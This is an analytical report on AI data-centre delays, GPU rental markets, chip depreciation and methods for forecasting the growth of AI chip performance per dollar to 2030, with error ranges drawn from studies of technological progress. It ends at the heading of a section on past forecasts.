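Early in 2026, Sightline Climate forecast that 30% to 50% of the large data centres due that year would be late. According to Latitude Media, it had counted 140 projects worldwide totalling at least 16 gigawatts, of which only 5 gigawatts were under construction. At typical build times, most of the other 11 gigawatts could not open by December. Sightline had also found that 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported the same figures from a firm called Currence, a match too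 close to count as independent confirmation.

Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that much of this capacity was never realistic. One developer promised 300 megawatts in 2026 at a 5-gigawatt campus called Data City, but satellite images show no work there. They also argue that Sightline missed a lot of real construction, since the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under way in the US. Over six months, SemiAnalysis' forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for sites hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for sites they rent.

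Sightline's figure is the share of announced capacity that will miss its announced date. SemiAnalysis leaves doubtful projects out of its forecast from the start, so their delays can't change it. The forecast's revisions are small, which makes it stable but not necessarily accurate.

The results so far support Sightline on announced dates. Half of the capacity in SynMax's test was late, and in April SynMax's data showed almost 40% of American projects at risk of delay, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reported that the companies involved denied being behind schedule.

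The evidence on total capacity supports SemiAnalysis. Sightline counted nearly 6 gigawatts of openings worldwide in 2025, whereas SynMax counted about 11 in the US alone, so Sightline's database probably misses many sites that get built. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reported record construction in the first half of 2026, with only 1.4% of capacity in the main American markets vacant. The final count for 2026 isn't available yet, but SynMax forecast about 10 gigawatts, close to its count for 2025.

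Forecasts should count a smaller share of the planned power for projects at an earlier stage. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) tracks more than 350 proposals for campuses of over 100 megawatts. Uptime expects developers to build half of these campuses, and half of those built to reach their planned power, so that a quarter of the planned power comes into use. But this estimate leaves out the power from campuses that are built and fall short of their plans. If those campuses reached half of their planned power on average, the share would be 37.5%.

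Knuhtsen and colleagues identify the more likely projects by looking for at least two of three things: secured land, a definite source of power and approved permits. Deposits on equipment with long waiting times are another good sign.

### Local opposition

Opponents are now stopping or slowing many projects before construction begins. The research firm Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth more than $130 billion, that developers delayed or cancelled in the first three months of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). That matched the scale of opposition in all of 2025. By April, legislators in at least 12 states had filed bills to freeze new data centre construction permits (Knuhtsen et al.).

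Such bans affect the forecast only where companies planned to build. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide ban passed by the legislature, but developers had planned less than 5 megawatts there anyway. Texas matters far more, with 15 of the 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks. In *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*, Industrial Info Resources presumes that a new moratorium on approvals in Texas will have little effect on projects already under construction.

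Most sites due in 2027 should already have their permits, so new bans will probably reduce openings mainly from 2028. The exceptions are sites that have started construction but still need approval for a pipeline or power plant, as in New Mexico.

### What six months of delay costs

Suppose that power arrives six months late at a site whose owner has already taken delivery of $30 billion of computers, Epoch AI's 2025 figure for a gigawatt of server power. At a 10% cost of capital, the money tied up costs

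$30 billion × 0.10 × 0.5 = $1.5 billion

This is the full cost only if the computers can make up the lost half-year at the end of their lives. If newer chips will make them obsolete on the same date anyway, the owner loses a tenth of a five-year life and has to bear the whole capital charge for those months:

$30 billion × 0.264 × 0.5 = $4.0 billion

That is about $22 million a day.

Counting lost revenue gives a higher figure. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* assumes that each megawatt earns $3.5 million a quarter for a hyperscaler and $5 million for a company that rents out GPUs. A one-gigawatt data centre delayed by six months would therefore lose $7 billion to $10 billion. At SynMax's figure of 916 H100-equivalents per megawatt, this implies a rent of $1.74 to $2.49 an hour per H100-equivalent, close to the contract prices of early 2026. Some of that revenue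 may only be postponed, since a customer whose contract starts late may still pay for its full length. The owner also saves about $0.3 billion on electricity during the delay.

Even the $4.0 billion is 28% of the $14 billion cost of the rest of the site. An owner could therefore pay over a quarter more for construction to avoid the delay and still break even. This helps explain why companies buy gas turbines, put computers in tents and pay electricians three times the usual wage.

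A delay costs much less if the owner learns of it before ordering the computers. At the 49% yearly trend, chips bought six months later would provide about 22% more speed per dollar, although rising memory prices could cancel much of that gain in 2027.

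## Why renting a chip can become dearer while chips improve

A delayed data centre's losses depend on the rent its chips would have earned. Chip rents rose steeply in 2026, even though new chips offered more speed per dollar than old ones. This was possible because production costs limit rents only in the long run.

### A floor but no ceiling

An H100 has to bring in about $1.24 an hour for its owner to earn a 10% return. The $250,000 estimate given earlier for an eight-chip H100 server and its networking comes to $31,250 per chip, or 94 cents an hour over five years at that return. Each chip and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, which adds 21 cents for the building and 9 cents for electricity at Epoch AI's prices. If the chip is idle a fifth of the time, the rent has to be $1.55 an hour.

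When rents drop below this level, companies stop buying chips to rent out, and growing demand eventually pushes rents back up. That can take years, because a company that already owns a chip gains from any rent above the 30 cents it costs to house and power it.

A shortage has no matching limit. Data centres take years to build, so rents rise until enough customers give up, and that point depends on what the chip's output is worth to them. SemiAnalysis argued in early 2026 that if AI tools return five to ten times their cost, rents have a long way to climb before demand weakens. (It also arranges chip rentals and sells rental data.)

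Better chips lower rents only if the supply of computing grows faster than demand. The world's 8-bit AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, but rents still rose, so demand at the old prices must have grown more.

### The H100 from 2023 to 2026

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes two price series for the H100. The composite index is a weighted average of prices across the market. The other series comes from surveys about one-year contracts, and the table gives the middle of the surveyed range.

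| Period | Composite index ($/hour) | One-year contract ($/hour) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2023 | – | 3.05 |
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | 2.98 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 2.35 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.00 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 1.70 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 1.78 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | 2.35 |
| April 2026 | – | 2.40 |

The price of one-year contracts fell by 44% from its 2023 level to October 2025. During the later part of that decline, owners had plenty of chips and undercut one another to keep them rented. At $1.70 an hour, the rent was not far above the full hourly cost of an H100.

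Demand then grew quickly, particularly from AI agents that work through many steps at once. By March 2026, half of the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for just 64 H100s or H200s had none left. Some tenants were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier, and others were subletting parts of their clusters. AI laboratories kept renewing the contracts on their older clusters, so those chips did not return to the market.

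The composite index showed almost none of this rise. It fell from $2.82 to $2.80 between January and March, while one-year contract prices rose by 32%. Providers rarely change their advertised on-demand prices, and from February they had no on-demand H100s to rent. In a shortage, the share of chips in use is a better guide to demand than the advertised price.

### What a B200 costs to rent

In early December 2026, published indexes of B200 rent ranged from $6.62 to $8.92 an hour, a gap of 35%. Silicon Data, which tracks chip rents, reported $7.21. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an "implied" price of $9.52 for 28 November, higher than any of the indexes.

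The difference between advertised and completed rental prices could account for most of that gap. In mid-October, the median advertised rate for an H100 was 29% above the index of completed rentals. The advertised figure came from only 36 listings, so a few expensive sellers could have raised it.

The choice of sellers also affects a price index. SemiAnalysis' composite gives hyperscalers more weight than smaller clouds. In early 2026, when one-year H100 contracts cost around $2 an hour, some customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for B200s that it could take back at short notice. The composite also rejects any price that jumps implausibly far in one step, which keeps out errors but could make the index lag behind a real jump in the market.

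Even one provider can charge its customers very different rents. Cape Fear Advisors (*Adding It Up*, 2026) calculated from filed contracts that SpaceX, which now runs the Colossus data centres, charges Anthropic about $5.27 per GPU-hour and Google $11.46. Anthropic's average is probably lower partly because its lease included older H200s.

### Rent per unit of speed

The B200 does about 5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, or 10 quadrillion at 4 bits. The H100 does 1.979 quadrillion at 8 bits and has no faster format. Dividing the hourly rents by these speeds gives:

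| | H100 at $2.74 an hour | B200 at $7.21 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hourly rent per quadrillion operations/s at 8 bits | $1.38 | $1.44 |
| The same in each chip's shortest format | $1.38 (8-bit) | $0.72 (4-bit) |

At equal precision, renting the newer chip saved nothing. According to Epoch AI's figures, the closely related GB200 provides 1.76 times as much speed per dollar of purchase price as an H100, so the chips' owners kept the benefit of that improvement. Customers who could use 4-bit arithmetic paid about half as much per operation. But a year earlier, in October 2025, a one-year H100 contract had cost 86 cents per quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, so even these customers were only 16% better off than H100 renters had been then.

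Temple 8, an investor newsletter, puts the B200's output at about 12,305 tokens a second in 4-bit arithmetic and the H100's at about 3,000. At the rents above, a million tokens cost 25 cents on an H100 and 16 cents on a B200, which is 36% less.

These comparisons depend heavily on the H100's rent, which dates from October and may be too low. In late November the market rate for an H200, which has the same processor and more memory, was $6.53 an hour according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The extra memory is unlikely to more than double the rent, so the two figures probably come from different kinds of deal. If older chips did rent for $6.53 an hour, the B200 was the cheaper choice in every format.

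### Why long contracts pay less

Owners of large clusters usually quote rent per megawatt. SemiAnalysis counts 50 megawatts as about 24,000 GB300 chips, so $1 million per megawatt per year is roughly 24 cents per chip per hour. Cape Fear Advisors collected the contracts below, which involve three GPU rental companies: CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale.

| Length of commitment | Contract | Million dollars per megawatt per year | Dollars per GB300-hour |
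| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 to 6 months | CoreWeave, third quarter of 2026 | about 40 | 9.50 |
| 3 years | IREN, recent customers | over 20 | 4.80 |
| 5 years | IREN to Nvidia | 18.2 to 18.7 | 4.30 to 4.40 |
| 5 years or more | Nscale, average | 13.5 | 3.20 |
| 5 years | IREN to Microsoft | 9.7 | 2.30 |

The hourly figures are approximate, because the contracts cover several kinds of chip and CoreWeave doesn't disclose how it counts megawatts. Converted the same way, Epoch AI's yearly cost of $8.5 million per megawatt is about $2.00 an hour. Microsoft therefore pays IREN a little more than the cost of ownership, while CoreWeave's short-term customers pay almost five times as much as that cost.

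In October 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs about $50 billion, and he put its revenue at $40 billion a year. At that rate, an owner would recover the investment in fifteen months, before running costs. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the $40 billion matches the price of contracts lasting a few months, and that Nvidia pays less than half as much on its own five-year lease.

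Cheaper loans explain part of the discount on long contracts. According to SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan*, most banks still rely on a customer or guarantor with a strong credit rating, because they know little about the rental market. IREN borrowed at about 7.1% against its Microsoft contract and at 9.0% for customers with weaker credit. But over five years the capital recovery factor (the yearly charge as a share of the upfront cost) is 0.245 at 7.1% and 0.257 at 9.0%, so the cheaper loan lowers the yearly charge by only 5%. Long contracts also spare the owner from finding new tenants and let it borrow more, but these benefits can hardly explain a price less than half as high.

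The larger reasons are probably that owners expected rents to fall and signed the contracts at different times. CoreWeave raised its prices by about 25% in July 2026 alone, so an older contract looks cheap whatever its length. Customers also differ. The bank HSBC estimates that hyperscalers earn $17 million to $18 million per megawatt, which gives them a good margin on capacity leased at Microsoft's rate.

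### The forward curve and its miss

If contracts of different lengths start on the same day, their prices imply a rent for the later years. Suppose that a contract lasting a years costs P_a per year and one lasting b years costs P_b. Ignoring interest, the implied yearly rent between years a and b is

(b × P_b − a × P_a) / (b − a)

If a one-year contract costs $4 an hour and a two-year contract costs $3.50 an hour, for example, the implied price of the second year is $3 an hour. A forward curve plots these implied prices. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes Silicon Data's version as the industry's collective expectation of future on-demand prices.

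That expectation was wrong for 2026. In November 2025, Silicon Data's curve implied that a B200 would rent for $3.91 an hour a year later. When that date came, its index stood at $7.21, so the forecast was 46% below the actual price.

Forward prices can be lower than the rents owners expect, because an owner may accept less in return for certainty. But even if owners had accepted a fifth less than they expected, they would have been expecting $4.89, still 32% too low. The curve quantified the industry's general expectation that rents would fall.

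In a shortage, the bias can reverse. By April 2026, Silicon Data found that some long contracts cost more than renting chips on demand, because companies were paying extra to secure future supply.

Contracts signed in the autumn of 2026 again implied a large fall in rent. CoreWeave's price was $40 million a year for six months, and IREN's was $20 million a year for three years. With these prices, the formula gives $16 million a year for the remaining two and a half years, a drop of 60%. IREN was also negotiating at around $25 million a year, which would imply a drop of 45%. The method is unreliable when the contracts come from different sellers and dates. For example, combining IREN's three-year price with Microsoft's older five-year deal gives an impossible rent of minus $5.8 million a year for the last two years.

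Given this miss, a forecaster should put a wide range around any rent the curve implies. A year ahead, that range should at least allow for a rent nearly twice as high, and for a similar error in the other direction. One miss doesn't prove that these curves always run too low, since a single surge in demand caused it.

### The fall in November 2026

Late in 2026, rents for some of the newest chips began to fall. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported on 30 November that a sudden surplus was testing the belief that demand was limitless. According to Parekh, the company Ornn's index of completed deals showed rents down 24% for the B300 since mid-October, and down 16% for the H200 and about 9% for the B200 since early November.

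SpaceX reportedly cut the rent it charges for small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* reported that SpaceX was offering these H200s to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the going rate.

SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell by 10% in November, the first monthly drop on record for most of these contracts. It attributes the fall to growing supply rather than weaker demand, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). For most of 2026, five-year deals had absorbed nearly all new chips, leaving so few for shorter contracts that the prices of those contracts meant little. Once more chips became available, trading picked up and a lower price emerged.

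Some of that supply came from a one-time change in American export rules. The new rule stops Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips through data centres in Southeast Asia, so about 300 megawatts of capacity, or roughly 144,000 GB300s, now needs new tenants. Because few chips are available for short-term rent, this extra supply could plausibly account for much of November's dip, and the effect would fade once the chips were rented again.

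But the rule can't explain the larger increase coming. Nvidia and its partners are bringing more than 600 megawatts to market, mostly on contracts of one to three years, and SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts, partly for short-term rental. The 300 megawatts is only about 8% of the total from the three sources. Customers can already book up to 20,000 GB300s for February 2027. In June, JPMorgan estimated that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

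Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied that the market had split in two. *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports him as saying that clusters of up to roughly 5,000 GPUs were getting cheaper while tightly connected ones cost more. Musk has an interest in high rents, but SpaceX was also trying to rent GB300s that were already running from others, which suggests that the shortage hadn't ended. EconoTimes also reported that the B300's rental price fell by 5.7% in the week to 28 November, while the B200's rose by 4.7% and those of the H100 and H200 also rose.

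Falling prices for AI services are a more worrying sign for chip owners. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported that businesses were using more AI but that their spending was growing much more slowly, especially among the heaviest users. B200 rents rose by 48% between late August and late November, while Anthropic's token prices fell by 49%. A company renting B200s and charging those prices would have to sell 2.9 times as many tokens per hour as before to cover the rent. Better software can provide some of that increase, but probably not all of it in three months.

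If rents fell back to production cost, the drop would be much bigger than November's. If a B200 costs its owner about $2 an hour, an estimate based on the GB200 model, its rent could fall by more than 70% from $7.21 before new purchases stopped covering their costs.

### How long a chip keeps its value

Rents also matter to an accounting dispute about depreciation, the charge companies record each year to spread a chip's price over its expected useful life. For the $26 billion of servers and networks in a one-gigawatt site, equal yearly charges would be $8.7 billion over three years or $4.3 billion over six. Assuming the longer life raises reported profit by over $4 billion in each of the first three years, without changing the cash the owner receives.

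In 2025, financial analysts criticised cloud companies for spreading the price of a chip over six years in their accounts. The analysts expected each new generation of chips to make the last one nearly worthless. If rents fell by a third every year, in line with Epoch AI's trend of speed per dollar rising 49% a year, a chip would earn 77% of its six-year rent in the first three years. Equal yearly charges would write off only half of its price by then, so the company's accounts would overstate the chip's remaining value.

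The chip would still be worth running. At that rate of decline, an H100's rent would take more than four years to fall from $1.70 in October 2025 to the 30 cents it costs to house and power the chip. By then, an H100 installed in early 2023 would be about seven years old. So even if the critics are right about how quickly a chip loses value, they could be wrong about when its owner would switch it off.

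So far, the decline they expected hasn't happened. H100s have rented for as much in their third year as in their first. CoreWeave has signed a new three-year contract for A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, on terms it normally gets for a one-year contract. Temple 8 adds that more expensive memory raises the cost of replacing a chip, which supports the price of chips already installed.

This evidence rules out a three-year life for chips bought in 2023, but it all comes from a market where either demand was unusually high or memory was unusually scarce. Microsoft's contract with IREN pays about $48 million per megawatt over five years for a site that cost $43 million to $45 million to build and equip, excluding electricity, staff and interest. IREN's profit depends largely on how much it can still earn from those chips in their sixth year.

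## Turning a past trend into a forecast with error bars

The earnings of IREN's chips in their sixth year will depend on how much better new chips are by then. Forecasting that improvement means projecting performance per dollar several years ahead and estimating how far off the projection could be.

### Two rules for projecting cost

The simplest rule is that cost falls by the same percentage every year:

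C = C₀ × e^(−gt)

Here C₀ is today's cost, t is the number of years ahead and g is the yearly rate of decline. The formula is the general form of Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. For AI chips, C is the price of a unit of speed, so performance per dollar grows at the same rate g.

Wright's law, the learning-curve rule mentioned earlier, makes cost depend on production instead of time. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying aircraft factories:

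C = B × Z^(−w)

Z is the total number of units the industry has ever made, and B and w are constants. Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates that w is 0.38 for solar panels, so each doubling cuts their cost by 23%.

Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast if total production, Z, grows exponentially. Substituting Z = Z₀ × e^(rt) into Wright's law gives a cost proportional to e^(−wrt), which is Moore's law with g = wr. For solar panels, r was 0.318 and wr was 0.121, which matches the measured yearly decline in the logarithm of the price.

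We can rarely tell from past data which rule is right, because Z is a running total and smooths out good and bad years. According to a formula that Lafond and colleagues derive, if production grows by about 10% a year, Z's growth rate fluctuates less than a quarter as much as production's.

American arms production in the Second World War is an exception because it surged and then shrank for reasons that had little to do with cost. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) attributed 33% to 60% of the fall in costs to time alone, depending on the dataset, and about as much to production experience. At Ford, for instance, the labour needed for each M-20 armoured car kept falling after monthly output had peaked. But wartime factories mostly made fixed designs, while AI chips improve mainly through new ones, so the split for chips could be quite different.

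### Where the rules disagree about AI chips

AI chip production has not grown at a steady rate. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that quarterly sales, measured in computing power, grew at a rate of roughly sixfold a year in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Applying Wright's law requires the total ever produced, including chips sold before Epoch AI's quarterly data begin in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's total computing power has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. At that pace, those earlier chips would add up to about one year's sales at the early-2023 rate. With that starting total, cumulative production roughly quadrupled between mid-2023 and mid-2024, and rose about 3.5-fold over the following year.

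Wright's law therefore predicts slightly slower progress in the second year. But according to Epoch AI, chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024. A delay could explain this, since it takes years to apply experience with one generation of chips to the next. Moore's law did no better, because it predicts equal gains in both years.

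Over the whole period, the price of a unit of performance fell by about 20% per doubling of production, which is also the classic estimate for aircraft. That gives a w of about 0.33. The two rules imply very different gains between the end of 2025 and the end of 2030:

| Rule and assumption | Gain in performance per dollar |
| --- | --- |
| Moore's law at 49% a year | 7.3-fold |
| Wright's law, sales of computing power growing 2.5-fold a year | 4.7-fold |
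| Wright's law, sales staying at their late-2025 rate | 1.8-fold |

If spending on AI collapsed, a forecaster using Wright's law would expect chips to improve much more slowly, while one using Moore's law would keep the same forecast. The Wright's law calculation is partly circular, though. Computing power sold equals spending multiplied by performance per dollar, so better chips raise measured production even if factories make no more of them.

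### Tests on other technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six forecasting rules on 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and memory chips, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They used hindcasting, which meant fitting each rule to the data up to a past year, forecasting the following years and comparing the forecasts with what happened. They repeated this for every possible starting year.

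Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined time and production fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. The accuracy of a forecast therefore depends more on how erratic the technology's costs are than on which of these rules the forecaster picks.

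In a later test on 51 technologies, Lafond and colleagues found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law, even though they gave it the true figures for future production. A forecaster would have to predict production too, which would probably cancel the advantage. Moore's law is the simpler choice if production is likely to keep growing as before. Wright's law is more useful for estimating how a boom or slump in production would affect costs.

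Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for how large the errors in Moore's law forecasts should be. They tested it with 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, each using only six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast at about the rate the formula predicts. More than about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slower than forecast, although few technologies had enough data to test this.

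The sample somewhat favours extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear power and crude oil. A forecaster working partway through that record could not have known which technologies to leave out.

### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock, whose standard deviation is K. The shocks are permanent, so an unusually bad year raises expected costs in every later year.

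Suppose that a forecaster averages the last m yearly changes and projects the result t years ahead. The forecast can go wrong because new shocks accumulate, which contributes a variance of K²t. It can also go wrong because the estimated yearly change is itself slightly off, with a variance of K²/m. The forecast repeats that mistake in each of the t years, which multiplies its variance by t². Together these give

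variance of the forecast error = K² × (t + t²/m)

For a five-year forecast based on three yearly changes, the bracket is 5 + 25/3, or 13.3, and misjudging the trend accounts for almost two-thirds of it. With 18 yearly changes, the bracket shrinks to 6.4, of which 5 comes from future shocks that more past data cannot reduce.

The forecaster must also estimate K, and a short record gives a poor estimate. If K is estimated from the same m changes, the expected squared error rises by a further factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which becomes infinite when m falls to 3. Epoch AI's three years of AI chip data contain two changes between yearly averages, the 23% and the 91%. Their logarithms, 0.21 and 0.65, have a standard deviation of 0.31, but with only two data points, the formal 90% range for 2030 would run from less than 1/3,000 of the central forecast to more than 3,000 times it.

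Using quarterly data instead doesn't solve the problem. It gives eleven changes, but most of the variation among them comes from one event, the switch to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

A forecaster can get a usable range by estimating K from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically, with K equal to about 0.02 + 0.76g. For growth of 49% a year, g is 0.40 and K is 0.32. Their estimates of K for similar hardware are 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM (ordinary computer memory), so 0.32 is a reasonable figure for AI chips.

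The range also has to widen because a good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it. Farmer and Lafond had to set the parameter for this effect to 0.63 to match the errors in their hindcasts, and that value roughly doubles the variance in long forecasts. The effect looks much weaker in computer hardware, with estimates of 0.19 for transistors, 0.14 for DRAM and −0.15 for hard disks.

### A forecast for 2030

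If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, it will be 7.3 times as high at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2025 (1.49⁵ ≈ 7.3). Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate is 36% to 66% a year, which gives a range of 4.7 to 12.6 times. If performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, close to the rate Epoch AI measured in 2022, it would be 4 times as high.

The range from 4.7 to 12.6 covers only uncertainty about the past trend. Adding the noise from the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.32 × √13.3, or 1.17, for the logarithm. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations, or 1.92, each way. Since e^1.92 is 6.8, the range runs from 7.3 ÷ 6.8 to 7.3 × 6.8, or 1.1 to 50.

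A longer record narrows this considerably. Del Sozzo and colleagues' trend for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs covers 18 years. Their 41% a year is about 38% after inflation of 2.5%, for which the rule above gives a K of 0.26. The table compares the results:

| Basis of the forecast | Central gain by 2030 | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 49% a year, uncertainty about the growth rate only | 7.3-fold | 4.7 to 12.6 |
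| 49% a year, future shocks only | 7.3-fold | 2.3 to 24 |
| 49% a year, both sources of error, 3 years of data | 7.3-fold | 1.1 to 50 |
| The same, with shocks that reinforce each other | 7.3-fold | 0.7 to 79 |
| 38% a year, both sources of error, 18 years of data | 5.0-fold | 1.7 to 15 |
| The same, with shocks that reinforce each other | 5.0-fold | 1.2 to 21 |

The last row is the safest basis for planning. It uses the longest record, and thousands of hindcasts support its allowance for reinforcing shocks. The evidence for a weaker effect in computer hardware comes from only three series. The range could still be too wide, because AI chips improve in jumps followed by pauses, so a good year may be followed by a bad one that partly cancels it. It could also be too narrow, because the 18-year trend is for 16-bit speed at launch prices, and applying it to Epoch AI's measure adds an error that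 the formula doesn't include.

The median forecast is a fivefold increase, from 1.4 trillion to about 7 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, in constant 2025 dollars. The gain has a 50% chance of falling between 2.8-fold and 8.9-fold. The average gain is higher, at about sevenfold, because the range extends much further above the median than below it.

The same method gives a probability for the earlier forecast that performance per dollar will at least double, to 2.8 trillion, by the last quarter of 2028. The central forecast for three years is a 2.6-fold gain, with a standard deviation of 0.61 in the logarithm, so the chance of at least doubling is about two in three. Rubin's figure of about 2.5 trillion, or 2.0 trillion if its memory costs extra, makes doubling somewhat more likely.

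### Forecasting each part separately

Extrapolation treats the cost as a single number. A bottom-up forecast projects each component and then combines them, which helps when one component has stopped improving. For example, *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) separated the cost of the plant from the cost of the fuel. According to Farmer and Lafond, plants became cheaper until around 1980 and then more expensive, while the price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years.

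Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal power, which limits what cheaper plants alone can save. Typical plants turn about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity, so even doubling their efficiency would only halve the fuel bill. A trend line fitted to total costs from before 1980 would not have predicted the reversal in plant costs or the limit fuel puts on savings.

For an AI chip, the equivalent breakdown is

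performance per dollar = speed × (1 − gross margin) / production cost

The table below multiplies together plausible changes in each part between the end of 2025 and the end of 2030. In all three cases, new manufacturing processes continue to bring a 1.6-fold gain in speed every two years. In the low case, memory stays at the $53 per gigabyte that Bernstein expects for 2027, and capacity doesn't increase. In the middle case, memory returns to $15 per gigabyte, but each chip carries twice as much. In the high case, memory is cheap, capacity doesn't increase, and Nvidia's gross margin returns to its level before the AI boom.

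| Change by 2030 (end of 2025 = 1) | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed from more transistors | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Speed from better design | 1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Production cost per chip | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Gain from a lower margin | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Performance per dollar | 1.2 | 2.6 | 10 |

The 1.4 for better design is roughly the part of Rubin's gain over the GB300 at 4 bits that did not come from its extra transistors. Production costs start from the B200's, adjusted for the GB300's larger memory.

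The middle case is only about half the extrapolated fivefold gain. Memory is part of the reason, but bottom-up forecasts also tend to be too pessimistic because they leave out inventions nobody has thought of yet. A forecaster who listed the parts of the P100 in 2016 would probably have missed the tensor cores that Nvidia introduced a year later. A long trend includes the effect of such surprises, though it doesn't identify the next one.

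The cases are scenarios, so the table doesn't show how likely each one is. Treating the parts as independent would make extreme results look rarer than they are, because a shortage, for example, can both raise memory prices and protect Nvidia's margin.

Bottom-up forecasting works best over the next two or three years, when chip designs, supply contracts and factory plans are already known. It would have warned buyers about memory prices in 2026, which a trend in past chip prices could not have done. It also works better than a trend when the costs of the parts move in different directions, as they do in a whole data centre.

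Suppose by 2030 servers and networks give five times as much computing per dollar and four times as much per watt, while construction costs per megawatt rise by 28% in real terms. Servers and networks now make up 68% of the site's capital cost, and construction makes up 32%. The capital cost of each unit of computing then falls to 0.68/5 + 0.32 × 1.28/4, or 24% of its present level. That is a 4.2-fold improvement, so applying the fivefold gain in servers and networks to the whole site would overstate the progress.

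For periods longer than about three years, extrapolation is usually the better starting point for chips, but estimating the parts separately is still useful for checking its extremes. A 21-fold gain by 2030, the top of the 90% range, would require growth of 84% a year. That is about twice the rate in the table's high case, so it would probably require a new kind of chip or a much larger fall in margins.

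### Common mistakes

Forecasters can get very different forecasts from a short series by choosing when it starts or ends. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, growth between the first and last quarters was 40% a year. It was 78% a year if the series starts in the second quarter of 2024, and 5% if it ends there. Projected over five years, these rates give gains of 5.4-fold, 18-fold and 1.3-fold. The fitted rate of 49% uses all twelve quarters, but it also depends on when the series begins and ends.

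Comparing chips at the same stage of their generation reduces this problem. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did at its launch in 2016. That is again an improvement of 49% a year over nine years, although it includes gains from tensor cores and 4-bit arithmetic.

Another common mistake is to treat such one-time gains as part of a steady trend. A gain by a factor G within a record of m years adds roughly (ln G)/m to the yearly logarithmic growth rate. The tenfold gain from tensor cores and direct 16-bit support adds 0.13 a year over 18 years. Removing it lowers the 38% trend to about 21%, and the five-year gain from 5.0-fold to 2.6-fold. Removing every one-time gain would be too pessimistic, though, since designers have found several in the past 18 years. The forecast should depend on whether another of similar size is likely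 by the forecast date.

Forecasters also often confuse the uncertainty of a past growth rate with the uncertainty of the future outcome. In Epoch AI's 2022 study, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, the 95% interval for the doubling time corresponds to five-year gains of 3.6-fold to 4.7-fold. The interval is narrow because the study used 470 GPUs, but they came from only 15 years. Adding more GPUs from the same years helps to estimate the past trend more precisely but provides little information about how the trend changes.

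Farmer and Lafond's formula, applied to those 15 years, gives a 95% range of 1.3-fold to 13-fold, even assuming that shocks don't reinforce each other. If the formula is right, the actual five-year gain would fall outside the narrow interval about four times out of five.

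## How past forecasts of computing costs turned out

Hindcasts test a formula on past data. Forecasters also have to choose a measure, a starting value and a growth rate, and can get any of them wrong. Enough published forecasts have now reached their target dates to show which of these choices caused the errors.

### The chip industry's roadmap

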